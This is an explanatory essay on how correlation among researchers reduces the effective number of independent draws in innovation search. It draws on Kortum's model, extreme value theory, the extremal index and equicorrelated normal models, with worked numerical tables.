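# Correlated researchers and the effective number of independent draws

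## Research as independent draws, and what an effective number means

Economists often model innovation as a search through possible techniques, a few good and most poor. Researchers try them one after another, and the economy uses the best one found so far. In the simplest version, the independent-draws model, each attempt is a random draw from one fixed distribution of quality, and the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the others. Progress then depends only on the frontier, the highest draw so far. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods and the largest insurance losses, describes how that highest draw behaves.

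Real researchers train in the same places, read the same papers, use the same tools and copy what works. A thousand attempts by them may search no better than fifty unrelated ones, in which case a calculation that counts all thousand puts the frontier too high. This matters for AI because some people treat the number of competing labs as a reason to expect no large leap by any one of them. If the labs' attempts are alike, the labs have searched less thoroughly than their number suggests.

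### Kortum's search model

The standard version comes from the economist Samuel Kortum, who set out in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. If each researcher had produced inventions at a steady rate, patenting would have grown sixfold too.

Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), a working paper that preceded the article, gives the simplest version of his answer. Each researcher has ideas at random moments, at a constant average rate. Each idea is a way of making one product at some quality. The product is drawn at random from a fixed range, and the quality is drawn from a distribution F, where F(q) is the probability that a single idea has quality no higher than q. The researcher gets a patent only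 if the idea is better than every earlier idea for that product, and all other ideas are worthless. Because F does not change over time, the share of new ideas that improve on existing ones falls as the best existing qualities rise.

If researchers have had n ideas for a product, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the best, since each is equally likely to be. Each new best idea yields a patent, so the expected number of patents after n ideas is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 for ten ideas, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in cumulative research adds about 2.3 patents. A constant yearly flow of patents therefore requires research effort to grow by a constant percentage each year, which is roughly what Kortum saw in the American data.

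The shape of F, which has played no part so far, determines how large each improvement is. A steady flow of patents produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if the average patent raises quality by the same percentage whether the frontier is low or high. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x falls as a power of x, so with exponent 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on the model, gives the average improvement as the current frontier divided by one less than the exponent. With exponent 2, the average successful idea therefore doubles the frontier, whatever its current level.

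### The best of n draws

For any x, the frontier, which is the best of n draws, is at or below x exactly when all n draws are at or below x. A single draw is at or below x with probability F(x). If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the frontier is at or below x with probability F(x)^n.

If one draw in a hundred exceeds quality level x, then F(x) = 0.99. The chance that none of 100 independent draws exceeds x is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 draws, it is about 1 in 23,000.

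As n grows, the frontier advances, so F(x)^n shrinks towards zero at any fixed x that a draw can exceed. To get a stable shape, statisticians subtract a typical value of the frontier and divide by a typical spread, both of which depend on n. If the distribution of the rescaled frontier converges, it can take only three shapes, and the tail of F (how fast the probability of very good results falls) determines which. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) gives the conditions. If quality has no upper bound but its tail falls faster than any power of x, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, as it is for thin-tailed distributions such as the normal and exponential. A heavy tail that follows a power law, such as the Pareto, leads to the Fréchet distribution. If quality has a ceiling and the probability of landing near it follows a power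 of the remaining distance, the limit is the Weibull distribution. Research on a device whose efficiency has a physical limit might fit this case.

Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2020), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, warn that convergence to these limits is extremely slow. For a research field of realistic size, the exact averages are a better guide than the limiting shapes. This is the expected best of n independent draws:

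| Distribution of quality | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto (exponent 2, lowest value 1) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

The rows use different units, so values can only be compared within a row. The exponential row repeats the patent counts from Kortum's model because, under an exponential tail, each new record exceeds the old one by one unit on average, which makes the expected best equal to the expected number of records. The normal row has no exact general formula, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing it. The Pareto row stays close to the square root of πn.

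Cutting the number of draws from 1,000 to 100 lowers the expected best by 0.73 standard deviations under the normal distribution. Under the exponential it falls by 2.3, a little under a third, and under the Pareto it falls from 56 to 18, more than two thirds. At any scale, a tenfold cut subtracts about 2.3 from the exponential's expected best, which matters less as the expected best rises, but divides the Pareto's by about 3.2. A field with a thin tail can therefore waste most of its effort on duplication and still end up near where it would have been, while the same waste would set a heavy-tailed field back substantially.

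It is hard to say which row of the table research resembles. The evidence is indirect, because it concerns money and covers only ideas that somebody thought worth patenting, licensing or funding. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, assembled twelve samples of patents, university royalties, start-ups and new drugs. The top tenth of cases held between 48% and 93% of the total value. Power laws fitted to the upper tails had exponents between about 0.4 and 1.4, which means heavier tails than in the Pareto row. At an exponent of 1, losing nine tenths of the draws reduces the typical best result by about nine tenths.

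*The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) had earlier found profits closer to the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normal, than to the Pareto. At realistic sizes, losing draws can still lower the typical best substantially under a lognormal, even though its tail falls faster than any power and so belongs with the thin tails in the Gumbel family. If the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of 2, a cut from 1,000 draws to 100 divides the typical best by about 4.3, a larger drop than in the Pareto row. The limiting family alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the typical best falls when draws are lost.

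Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that steady growth does not need a heavy tail if the number of draws rises fast enough. He treats ideas as recipes that each include or leave out any of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. The best of many exponential draws grows with the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so if researchers add ingredients at a steady percentage rate, the best recipe improves at the same rate. (With normal draws it improves at half the rate.) His model implies that the flow of valuable new ideas rises, whereas Kortum's implies a constant flow, and Jones finds that patents and publications have risen substantially. But the argument depends heavily on independence. It treats two recipes that differ in a single ingredient as unrelated draws, which seems unrealistic for most things one might cook or build.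 Jones does allow for duplication in the speed at which researchers evaluate new ingredients. He raises the number of researchers to a power λ, the parallel-research exponent, which is below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

### Where independence enters, and where it fails

The derivation requires independence only for the multiplication step. Whether or not the draws are independent, the chance that the frontier is at or below x is the joint probability that all n draws are at or below x. Only independence lets us split that joint probability into n separate factors. If 1,000 researchers all make the same attempt, the joint probability is F(x), the same as for one researcher.

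Copying is the simplest example of this effect. If 1,000 attempts contain only 50 distinct, independent ones, the cumulative distribution of the best result is F(x)^50. The expected best drops from 7.5 to 4.5 under the exponential tail and from 56 to about 13 under the Pareto.

Shared methods make teams' results partly dependent on one another. When a hundred teams build on one technique, each team's result depends partly on how good the technique is. If the technique limits how well any team can do, they all fall short together, and the last ninety teams add less than ninety independent draws would.

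Published results make later draws depend on earlier ones, because a failure steers people away from an approach and a success leads them to try similar ones. Kortum's working paper omits these spillovers for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant, and suggests adding them by letting successful research shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques. According to *Innovation as a search process*, the 1997 article does let the distribution improve as research accumulates. Everyone then benefits from common knowledge by drawing from a better distribution, but the model omits the drawback that common knowledge can make researchers' draws correlated, since they still draw independently of one another. They also cannot crowd into a popular area, because Kortum assumes that they cannot choose which product to work on, which he calls a strong assumption.

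The flat patent rate that motivated Kortum's model is little help in detecting correlation among researchers, because it is compatible with a good deal of correlation. The latest of n ideas has a 1/n chance of being a record as long as every idea is equally likely to be the best and there are no ties. A hundred ideas that share the strengths and weaknesses of one method can meet that condition as well as a hundred unrelated ideas, and both sets then yield about 5.2 patents on average. The improvements add up to less when the ideas share so much, but the number of patents doesn't reflect that. Outright copies are the exception, because a copy ties with its original and earns no patent.

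### The effective number of draws

The usual way to express the damage is as an effective number of draws, which is the number of independent draws whose best result would match the best of the actual, dependent draws. The definition must also specify what has to match, which can be the average best result, the median, or the chance that the best exceeds some level x. In the last case, let F(x) be the probability that a single draw is at or below x, and let P be the true probability that the best of the dependent draws is at or below x. The effective number n then satisfies F(x)^n = P, so n = log P / log F(x).

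An artificial example with a field of 1,000 researchers shows how much the answers can differ. With probability one half, they all pursue the same idea, so the field makes a single draw. Otherwise, they work independently and make 1,000 draws. Each researcher's result has the distribution F in either case, and the chance that the best result is at or below x is ½F(x) + ½F(x)^1000.

At a level that one draw in ten exceeds, the independent field almost certainly succeeds and the herd usually fails, so the field as a whole does about as well as 8 independent draws. At a level that one draw in a million exceeds, the same field does about as well as 500 independent draws, because nearly all the rare successes come when the researchers work independently. It takes 132 independent draws to match the field's median best result. The number needed to match its average best result depends on the tail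 of the distribution. It is about 12 under the normal distribution in the table, 39 under the exponential and 268 under the Pareto.

The effective number depends on the question. It is about 8 for whether the field will make any ordinary progress this year, and about 500 for the chance of an extraordinary result. A statement such as "these thousand researchers are worth fifty" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the question.

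Astrophysicists meet the same difficulty when they search many overlapping stretches of data for bursts of gamma rays and must allow for the number of places where chance could have produced a signal. *An All-Sky Search for Bursts of Very High Energy Gamma Rays* (2018) describes a simulation of two counts with a correlation of 50%, repeated 100 million times. The effective number of trials varied with how improbable a result was required to be, but it could not fall below one. The same minimum applies to researchers, who have made at least one draw however closely they copy each other. Their effective number can exceed n, though, because researchers who deliberately avoid repeating each other's work can do somewhat better than n independent ones.

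Work on language models has also produced effective numbers, but they do not all match the same quantity. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives one for the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a problem, which is similar to a frontier. Many others match the precision of an average. If every pair among n draws has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent draws. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for the share of correct answers when a model attempts the same question repeatedly. As n grows, the effective number levels off near 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials both count as about ten, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out.

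Even formulas built from correlations disagree. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), on price experiments in shops, compares the formula above with a common alternative that, when all the correlations are equal, replaces ρ with ρ². For 1,000 draws with correlation 0.1, the alternative gives 91 instead of 10. Neither figure describes the best of the draws. Adding draws doesn't remove an error they all share from their average, but it can still raise the maximum, because the draws also vary in ways they don't share. A low effective number for an average is therefore weak evidence that the search for a best result has stalled.

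The choice of count also creates incentives. Someone who lets a program try thousands of strategies needs to know whether the winner beats the best result that luck alone would produce. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) notes that when trials are correlated, the nominal count overstates what luck would produce, since there are fewer independent chances for a fluke. Its method still uses the nominal count while the search runs, because with an effective count, a search could lower its own standard by adding many near-duplicates to the record.

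There are very few exact results for strongly correlated draws, as Majumdar and colleagues remark, so the size of the correction depends on the form of the dependence. The correction is simplest when the draws form a sequence and their dependence fades with distance, because it is then often enough to scale n down by a single factor, the extremal index.

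## Draws related in sequence: the extremal index

When each paper in a line of work varies the one before it, the papers form a sequence of this kind. Neighbouring papers share most of their ideas and tend to do well or badly together, while papers fifty places apart may have little in common. Statisticians developed the theory for temperatures, floods and share prices. A hot day often follows another hot day, but this July's weather is very little help in predicting next July's.

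### Cutting the sequence into blocks

Majumdar and colleagues give a rough argument for the case where the correlation between two draws falls exponentially with the distance between them, and is small beyond a correlation length ξ. They divide the n draws into n/ξ blocks of length ξ. Draws within a block depend strongly on each other, but draws in different blocks are nearly independent. The frontier is the best of the block winners, where each winner is the best draw in its block. Because the winners are nearly independent, the theory of independent draws applies to them, so the rescaled frontier can still take only the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull shape.

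Neighbouring draws on either side of a border between blocks can still be dependent. Rigorous proofs therefore discard a stretch at the end of every block. The stretch is long enough for the dependence to fade, but so short compared with the block that it rarely contains the best draw.

If a line of work runs to 1,000 papers and the dependence lasts for ten, the papers form 100 blocks. The 1,000 papers are worth 100 independent ones only if the ten papers in each block are equally good. If they differ, the best paper in a block is better than a typical single paper, so the block is worth more than one independent draw. How much more depends on the extremal index, θ. A long block of r draws is worth θr independent draws.

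### Leadbetter's definition

*Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (Leadbetter, 1983) gives the standard definition of the extremal index. The definition uses a high threshold. A draw above the threshold is called an exceedance, and τ is the average number of exceedances in n draws. For example, if one draw in a thousand exceeds the threshold, τ is 1 for 1,000 draws. Dependence between draws doesn't change τ, because τ is n times the chance that a single draw exceeds the threshold.

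Dependence does affect the chance of having no exceedance at all, which is the chance that the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Let n grow, and raise the threshold with it so that τ stays fixed. For independent draws, the chance of no exceedance tends to exp(−τ), or 37% when τ is 1. If for dependent draws it tends to exp(−θτ), whatever τ is, the sequence has extremal index θ. In symbols, with uₙ for the threshold and Mₙ for the frontier:

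n(1 − F(uₙ)) → τ and P(Mₙ ≤ uₙ) → exp(−θτ).

With θ = 1/2 and τ = 1, the chance of no exceedance is exp(−½), or 61%. The sequence still produces one exceedance on average, so when it produces any, it tends to produce several.

The same block argument explains why one number works for every τ. Cut the sequence into k equal blocks, each with τ/k expected exceedances. If the blocks are nearly independent, the chance that the whole sequence has no exceedance is the chance for one block, raised to the power k. As a function of τ, the chance of no exceedance therefore equals the k-th power of its value at τ/k, for every whole number k. The only decreasing functions with this property are exponentials, and θ is the rate at which the exponential falls.

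Independent draws all stay below the threshold with probability F(u)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−τ), so the dependent draws do so with probability close to F(u)^(θn). Their effective number is therefore θn. When the extremal index is above zero and n is large, the whole distribution of the best result is close to that of θn independent draws, so the median and the chance of passing any very high level give the same effective number. In the field of 1,000 researchers who pursue a single idea half the time, by contrast, the effective number ran from about 8 to 500 depending on the question.

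Leadbetter also proves that θ cannot be larger than 1, even though researchers who avoid repeating each other can do slightly better than independent ones. Their advantage disappears in the limit because independent draws hardly ever produce two exceedances close together when the threshold is very high, so there is almost no overlap to avoid.

### How the dependence has to fade

The theory needs a stationary sequence, meaning one that behaves the same way statistically at every date. It also needs distant draws to be nearly independent, in the sense defined by Leadbetter's mixing condition, called D. If one group of draws is wholly earlier than another, with a gap between them, the chance that both groups stay below the threshold must be close to the product of their separate chances. The gap may lengthen as n grows, as long as it becomes a negligible share of n.

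This requirement is mild because it concerns only whether draws stay below one high threshold. Two distant papers may share a vocabulary, a dataset or a mediocre average without violating it. The probabilist George O'Brien later found that an even weaker version suffices, which compares only unbroken stretches of draws, whereas condition D compares arbitrary selections of them. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) starts from O'Brien's version.

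A separate condition, D′, limits clustering of exceedances among nearby draws. It requires that, for large n, the expected number of pairs of exceedances less than n/k draws apart approach zero as k increases. Exceedances then occur singly, θ equals 1, and the limiting behaviour of the frontier is the same as with independent draws.

Earlier work had nearly always assumed something like D′. Leadbetter found that little changes without it. If θ is above zero, the frontier has a limiting distribution exactly when independent draws from the same F would have one, and the two distributions belong to the same family, differing only in centre or scale. So if the quality of papers in a closely related chain has a Pareto tail, the limiting distribution of the frontier is still Fréchet.

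*Some Variations on the Extremal Index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) uses an anti-clustering condition much weaker than D′ to keep θ above zero. After an exceedance, the chance of another exceedance more than k draws later in the same block must approach zero as k increases. This permits short clusters but rules out very long stays above the threshold. When θ is zero, the dependence is so strong that no fixed fraction of n can serve as the effective number of draws. If independent draws would have a real chance of staying below a given level, the dependent sequence is almost certain to stay below it.

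### Clusters of good results

If θ is below 1, exceedances arrive in clusters, and 1/θ is usually the average number of exceedances in a cluster. Buriticá and colleagues calculate this using blocks of r draws. The expected number of exceedances in a block is r times the chance that one draw exceeds the threshold. Dividing this by the chance that the block contains at least one exceedance gives the average number in blocks that have any. This average tends to 1/θ as the blocks lengthen and the threshold rises.

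Suppose one draw in a hundred exceeds a high threshold, so a thousand draws produce ten exceedances on average. If the exceedances come in clusters of four, there are about 2.5 clusters on average, and the chance that no draw exceeds the threshold is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. For independent draws, that chance is below 1 in 20,000. The other three exceedances in each cluster don't make the sequence more likely to cross the threshold, because the first has already crossed it.

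*Inference for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values* (Robert, 2009) describes exceedances in the limit as a compound Poisson process. Clusters begin at random times, independently of each other, with an average of θτ clusters over the whole sequence, and each cluster contains a random number of exceedances.

Borovkov and Novak (2010) prove in *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* that any distribution of cluster sizes can occur. Their construction resembles repetitive research. The sequence takes a random level of quality, keeps it for a random number of steps, then draws a new level. The extremal index θ is 1 divided by the average length of a run. If half of all ideas lead to one paper and half lead to seven papers of equal quality, the average run is four, so θ is 1/4 and 1,000 papers count as 250 draws. The count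 would be the same if every idea led to exactly four papers, because in the limit run lengths affect the frontier only through their average.

Borovkov and Novak also consider clusters whose average size is infinite. They cap the length of each run at a limit that rises with the run's quality, so only excellent levels can persist for very long. The extremal index of this sequence is zero. A field that works longer on better ideas could have an extremal index close to zero, since it would publish the most papers on the ideas that are hardest to surpass.

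O'Brien's version of the index doesn't require defining a cluster. It defines θ as the limiting probability that, after one draw exceeds the threshold, no other does within a stretch of draws that is long but much shorter than n. Each cluster has one last exceedance, so if clusters average four exceedances, a quarter of all exceedances are the last in their cluster, and θ is 1/4.

However, 1/θ is not always the mean cluster size. In 1988 the statistician Richard Smith published a counterexample in which θ is 1/2 even though every cluster in the limit contains a single exceedance. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2019), in *Dynamical Counterexamples Regarding the Extremal Index*, built new counterexamples and explained the discrepancy. Their sequences come from a fixed rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. Near zero, the rule changes the number so little that the sequence stays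 there for a long time. Quality peaks at zero and at a second point, which the sequence leaves at once. Half of the exceedances therefore come singly and half in enormous clusters.

If 100 of 200 exceedances are isolated and the other 100 form one giant cluster, there are 101 clusters with an average size just under 2. As the threshold rises, such giant clusters become larger and rarer but still account for half of all exceedances. In the limit, they are too rare to appear, so every remaining cluster has size one. The index θ stays at 1/2 because half of the exceedances are still redundant. If the ordinary clusters instead contain two exceedances on average, θ is 1/4.

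In these examples, the average cluster size at every finite threshold is still close to 1/θ. The failure arises only because taking the average before the limit gives a different result from taking it after. It still matters in practice, because a short record is likely to contain no giant cluster. An observer would see isolated breakthroughs, infer that θ is close to 1, and miss the occasional long periods in which the field repeats itself.

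### Three sequences

In the easiest case, each result is the largest of three consecutive independent noise terms, so that Xₜ = max(Zₜ, Zₜ₊₁, Zₜ₊₂). For example, a group might report the best of its last three experiments each month. An exceptionally large noise term appears in three consecutive results, so exceedances come in clusters of three and the extremal index θ is 1/3.

This case can be solved exactly, without a limit theorem. If a noise term is at or below x with probability G(x), a single result is at or below x with probability F(x) = G(x)³. A thousand results involve 1,002 noise terms, so their maximum is at or below x with probability G(x)^1002 = F(x)^334. This is exactly the distribution of the maximum of 334 independent results drawn from F.

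The group's frontier is the best of all 1,002 experiments it ran, so this result does not mean that it wasted two thirds of its effort. The index θ compares the group's draws with independent draws that have the same marginal distribution, meaning the same distribution of quality when draws are taken one at a time. Here, each of those independent draws would itself be the best of three fresh experiments.

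A first-order autoregression is closer to a line of papers in which each inherits part of the previous one's quality. Paper t has quality Xₜ = φXₜ₋₁ + Zₜ, where φ lies between −1 and 1 and the noise Zₜ is whatever is new. If the noise has a power-law tail with exponent α, the absolute values |Xₜ| have extremal index θ = 1 − |φ|^α. The same formula holds for Xₜ itself if φ and the noise are both positive. With φ = 0.8 and α = 2, θ = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so 1,000 draws count as 360 independent ones.

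The formula is easy to derive from O'Brien's version. An extremely large value of X nearly always comes from one very large noise term. The noise that follows is tiny by comparison, so the next values are roughly φ, φ² and φ³ times the large one. Suppose φ is positive and X has just exceeded the threshold u. The next value also exceeds u if X was larger than u/φ, and under a power law, the chance of that given that X exceeds u is φ^α. If the next value falls below u, so do all the later ones until another large noise term arrives. The chance that the exceedance is the last in its cluster is therefore 1 − φ^α.

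Heavier tails make extreme draws cluster more. Scherer and colleagues' power-law fits to the rewards from innovation had exponents between about 0.4 and 1.4. If a chain of research had tails like that and φ were 0.8, its thousand draws would count as about 85 to 270 independent draws. The value of φ here is an assumption, because those fits don't measure how much one paper inherits from another.

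With normal noise instead, the same autoregression with φ = 0.8 has θ = 1. So does any stationary normal sequence whose correlation fades faster than 1 divided by the logarithm of the lag (the number of steps between two draws), a condition Simeon Berman found in 1964. *Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation* (2013) points out that even normal sequences with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, meet this condition.

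Correlation can reduce the precision of an average even when the extremal index, θ, is 1. In fractional Gaussian noise, a long-memory normal sequence, correlations can fall roughly as the inverse square root of the lag. The average of 1,000 such draws is then only as precise as the average of 32 independent ones, but θ is still 1, so in the limit the maximum is distributed as if the draws were independent.

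The reason is how far an exceedance overshoots the threshold. With normal draws and φ = 0.8, the draw after an exceedance of u is centred only a little above 0.8u, with a standard deviation of 0.6. As u rises, the gap of about 0.2u grows while the spread stays the same, so a second exceedance becomes less and less likely. Under a power law, exceedances overshoot in proportion to the threshold. With exponent 2, a quarter of them are more than twice as large as u however high u is, so the next draw still has a good chance of exceeding u too.

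Normal draws approach this limit slowly. With φ = 0.8, if one draw exceeds the level that only one draw in a thousand exceeds, the next draw also exceeds it about 26% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, the figure is still about 10%. By O'Brien's formula, a chain of 1,000 such papers counts as at most about 740 independent draws at the one-in-a-thousand level. Having 740 draws instead of 1,000 lowers the expected best result by only around a tenth of a standard deviation, because the normal tail is so thin.

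The three kinds of noise also show that the block argument is only rough, because correlation alone cannot determine θ. With φ = 0.8, correlation falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, giving a correlation length of about 4.5 and about 220 blocks in 1,000 draws. Normal noise and power-law noise with exponent 4 have identical correlations, so they give the same block count. But the power-law sequence counts as 590 draws, and the normal one counts as nearly all 1,000 when the threshold is high enough.

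### What happens to the best result

The effect of θ on the frontier depends on the tail. If H is the limiting distribution for independent draws, the dependent sequence has the limit H^θ. Raising H to the power θ multiplies every value by θ^(1/α) if H is Fréchet with exponent α, and shifts every value by log θ, which is negative, if H is Gumbel.

With a Pareto tail of exponent 2 and θ = 0.36, the factor is 0.6, so the expected best of 1,000 draws falls from 56 to about 34. With an exponential tail, the expected best falls by a fixed amount. Borovkov and Novak's construction, with exponential levels and an average run of four, has θ = 1/4. Since log(1/4) is about −1.4, the expected best of 1,000 draws falls from 7.5 to 6.1, and that of a million draws would also fall by 1.4.

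For the autoregression, heavier tails do damage twice. They lower θ, and they also make each lost draw more costly. This is the comparison for φ = 0.8:

| Noise | θ | 1,000 draws count as | Typical best result, compared with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1 | 0.20 | 200 | 20% |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 0.36 | 360 | 60% |
| Power law, exponent 4 | 0.59 | 590 | 88% |
| Normal (in the limit) | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

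All these figures assume a comparison with independent draws that have the same marginal distribution. This is a demanding comparison for the autoregression, because inheritance makes each result more likely to be excellent, and the independent draws have the same advantage. A large noise term can raise a result directly, through the previous result, through the one before that, and so on. Together, these routes make the tail of X heavier than the tail of the noise by a factor of 1 + φ^α + φ^(2α) + …, which equals 1/(1 − φ^α), the reciprocal of θ.

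The two effects cancel. With φ = 0.8 and α = 2, each paper is 2.8 times as likely to exceed a very high threshold as its new contribution alone would be, but the thousand papers count as only 360 independent ones. Since 2.8 × 360 is about 1,000, the best paper in the chain is about as good as the best from a thousand researchers who each started from nothing.

So an extremal index of 0.36 is not by itself evidence that building on earlier papers wastes effort. If those researchers would otherwise have started from scratch, the frontier is about the same either way. If they could have worked on a thousand unrelated problems with equally good foundations, the chain has lowered their frontier considerably. The loss from correlated research therefore depends on which alternative is realistic, and that can't be determined from θ.

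### Estimating the index from data

The blocks estimator divides the record into blocks and treats all exceedances in the same block as one cluster. The estimate is the number of blocks with at least one exceedance divided by the total number of exceedances. If 1,000 papers contain 20 exceedances that fall into 8 blocks, the estimate is 8/20, or 0.4. Long blocks may merge separate clusters, which makes the estimate too low, and short blocks may split a cluster, which makes it too high.

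The runs estimator uses O'Brien's version. For a chosen run length, it calculates the share of exceedances that are followed by at least that many draws below the threshold. Auld and Papastathopoulos note that the estimate is sensitive to the run length. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, each draw is the larger of a fresh noise term and the noise term from two steps earlier, so a large noise term appears twice, with an unrelated draw in between. The true index is 1/2, but with a run length of one, the estimator counts each pair as two clusters and gives an estimate near 1. A run length of two gives the right answer.

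The intervals estimator, which Christopher Ferro and Johan Segers introduced in 2003, estimates θ from the gaps between exceedances, without requiring a choice of run length. In the limit, a share 1 − θ of the gaps are negligible because they lie within a cluster, and the rest are exponential waiting times between clusters. The variance of the gaps divided by the square of their mean then tends to 2/θ − 1. If exceedances are isolated, this ratio is 1. A ratio of 3 corresponds to θ = 1/2, and a ratio of 9 to θ = 1/5.

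All three methods still require choosing a threshold, which Robert treats as the main difficulty. The theory concerns levels that very few observations exceed, so a statistician with a realistic record has to use a lower one. For research, this could easily mislead, because moderately good normal draws cluster noticeably even when θ is 1. The estimate would then exaggerate how much dependence limits the very best results. If the record happened to miss a giant cluster, the estimate would instead understate that limit.

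Estimates also have to allow for dependence that changes over time. Auld and Papastathopoulos prove that, under suitable mixing and regularity conditions, the average of the local indices replaces θ if the distribution of each draw stays the same. A field that spends half its time exploring widely, with a local index of 0.9, and half refining one method, with an index of 0.3, would behave like one with a constant index of 0.6.

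### Which research the index fits

The extremal index best suits a mature line of incremental work. Each paper changes a few features of the last, the influence of any one paper fades after some number of successors, and the range of likely quality stays roughly the same. The order of the papers is known, so the distance between two draws is well defined. With a sensible measure of quality, it would be possible to estimate the index θ and replace n with θn.

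Stationarity is the least realistic of these assumptions, since researchers usually hope that later papers will be better. If every improvement persists and each paper adds something to the total, quality follows a random walk. The correlation length is then as long as the sequence itself, so the sequence can't be divided into independent blocks. Results that Majumdar and colleagues derive for Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, give an estimate of about 25 for the average maximum of a walk of 1,000 steps with standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 independent draws with that standard deviation averages 3.2. Cumulative work can therefore reach much higher quality than isolated attempts, despite being far more correlated.

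In an intermediate case, a pull towards the average gradually erodes earlier gains. Majumdar and colleagues show that the maximum at first grows as the square root of time, as in a random walk, and slows to the square root of the logarithm of time only after the pull has had time to act. If influence in a field lasts for a hundred papers, a sequence of thirty would still be in the early phase, and a limit theorem about θ would be of little use.

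Many labs working at the same date do not form a sequence. If a thousand labs all rely on the same method and are listed alphabetically, the first and the last are as alike as any two neighbours. The success of one group of labs therefore provides information about the success of another, however far apart the two groups are in the list. The mixing condition fails in any order, because the dependence created by the shared method does not weaken with distance.

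## Draws that share a common component

A simple model of many labs working at once gives every pair of them the same correlation, ρ. Each lab's result has two parts. The common component, Z, is the same for everyone and might represent the promise of a method that all the labs use. The private component, Yᵢ, belongs to lab i alone and covers its own ideas, skill and luck. If Z and all the Yᵢ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the result of lab i is

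Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Yᵢ.

The square roots keep the variance of each result at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Any two results have only √ρ Z in common, so their correlation is ρ. This is also the share of each result's variance that comes from the common component. At ρ = 0 the labs are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all get the same result.

### How far the best result falls

The common component adds the same amount to every result, so it has no effect on which lab comes first. The frontier is therefore

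max Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) max Yᵢ.

Since Z averages zero, the expected best is √(1 − ρ) times the expected best of n independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, used the same approach to derive the variances and other moments of all the ranked draws from their values at ρ = 0.

With 1,000 labs and ρ = 0.5, the expected best falls from 3.24 to 2.29. About 56 independent draws would do as well.

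For large n, n correlated draws do about as well as n^(1−ρ) independent ones. The expected best of n independent normal draws grows as √(2 ln n), as Majumdar and colleagues show. Correlation multiplies this by √(1 − ρ), which gives √(2(1 − ρ) ln n), or √(2 ln n^(1−ρ)). In the example, the rule gives 32 instead of 56 because the approximation is still poor at n = 1,000.

| ρ | Expected best of 1,000 draws | Independent draws with the same expected best | n^(1−ρ) |
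|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 570 | 501 |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | 180 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 56 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 4 | 2 |

The effective number is a power of n, not a fixed fraction of it, so no single factor like the extremal index θ can correct for this kind of dependence. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand labs count as 5.6% of their number. A million labs count as about 2,000, which is only 0.2%. (Jones's exponent λ also raises the number of researchers to a power, but it describes the rate at which they evaluate ingredients, not the best result.)

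The formula √(1 − ρ) also holds for negative correlations, which would arise if labs deliberately spread out. The most negative correlation that all pairs can have at once is −1/(n − 1). At that limit, ten labs do as well as nearly 12 independent ones, but a thousand labs do only as well as about 1,006. Large fields can lose much more from similarity than they can gain from this kind of spreading out.

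### Lucky and unlucky fields

Adding more labs reduces the variation due to each lab's own luck, but not the variation due to the component they share. The best of 1,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 0.35, which shrinks slowly as n grows. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.75, and it never falls below √ρ, or 0.71, however many labs join.

When the common component is one standard deviation below average, the expected best of the thousand labs is 1.58, the same as for 11 independent draws. When it is one standard deviation above, the expected best is 3.00, the same as for about 440 independent draws. The figure of 56 describes an average over fields, most of which do noticeably better or worse. A low common component would not affect an outsider who doesn't use the common method.

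*Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) uses a similar sum to show that there is no short list of limiting distributions for the best of many correlated draws. It adds one shared random term v to many independent draws. If the best of the independent draws settles near a predictable value, as it does when they have a fixed ceiling, only v remains uncertain. The limiting distribution of the frontier is then the distribution of v, which could be anything.

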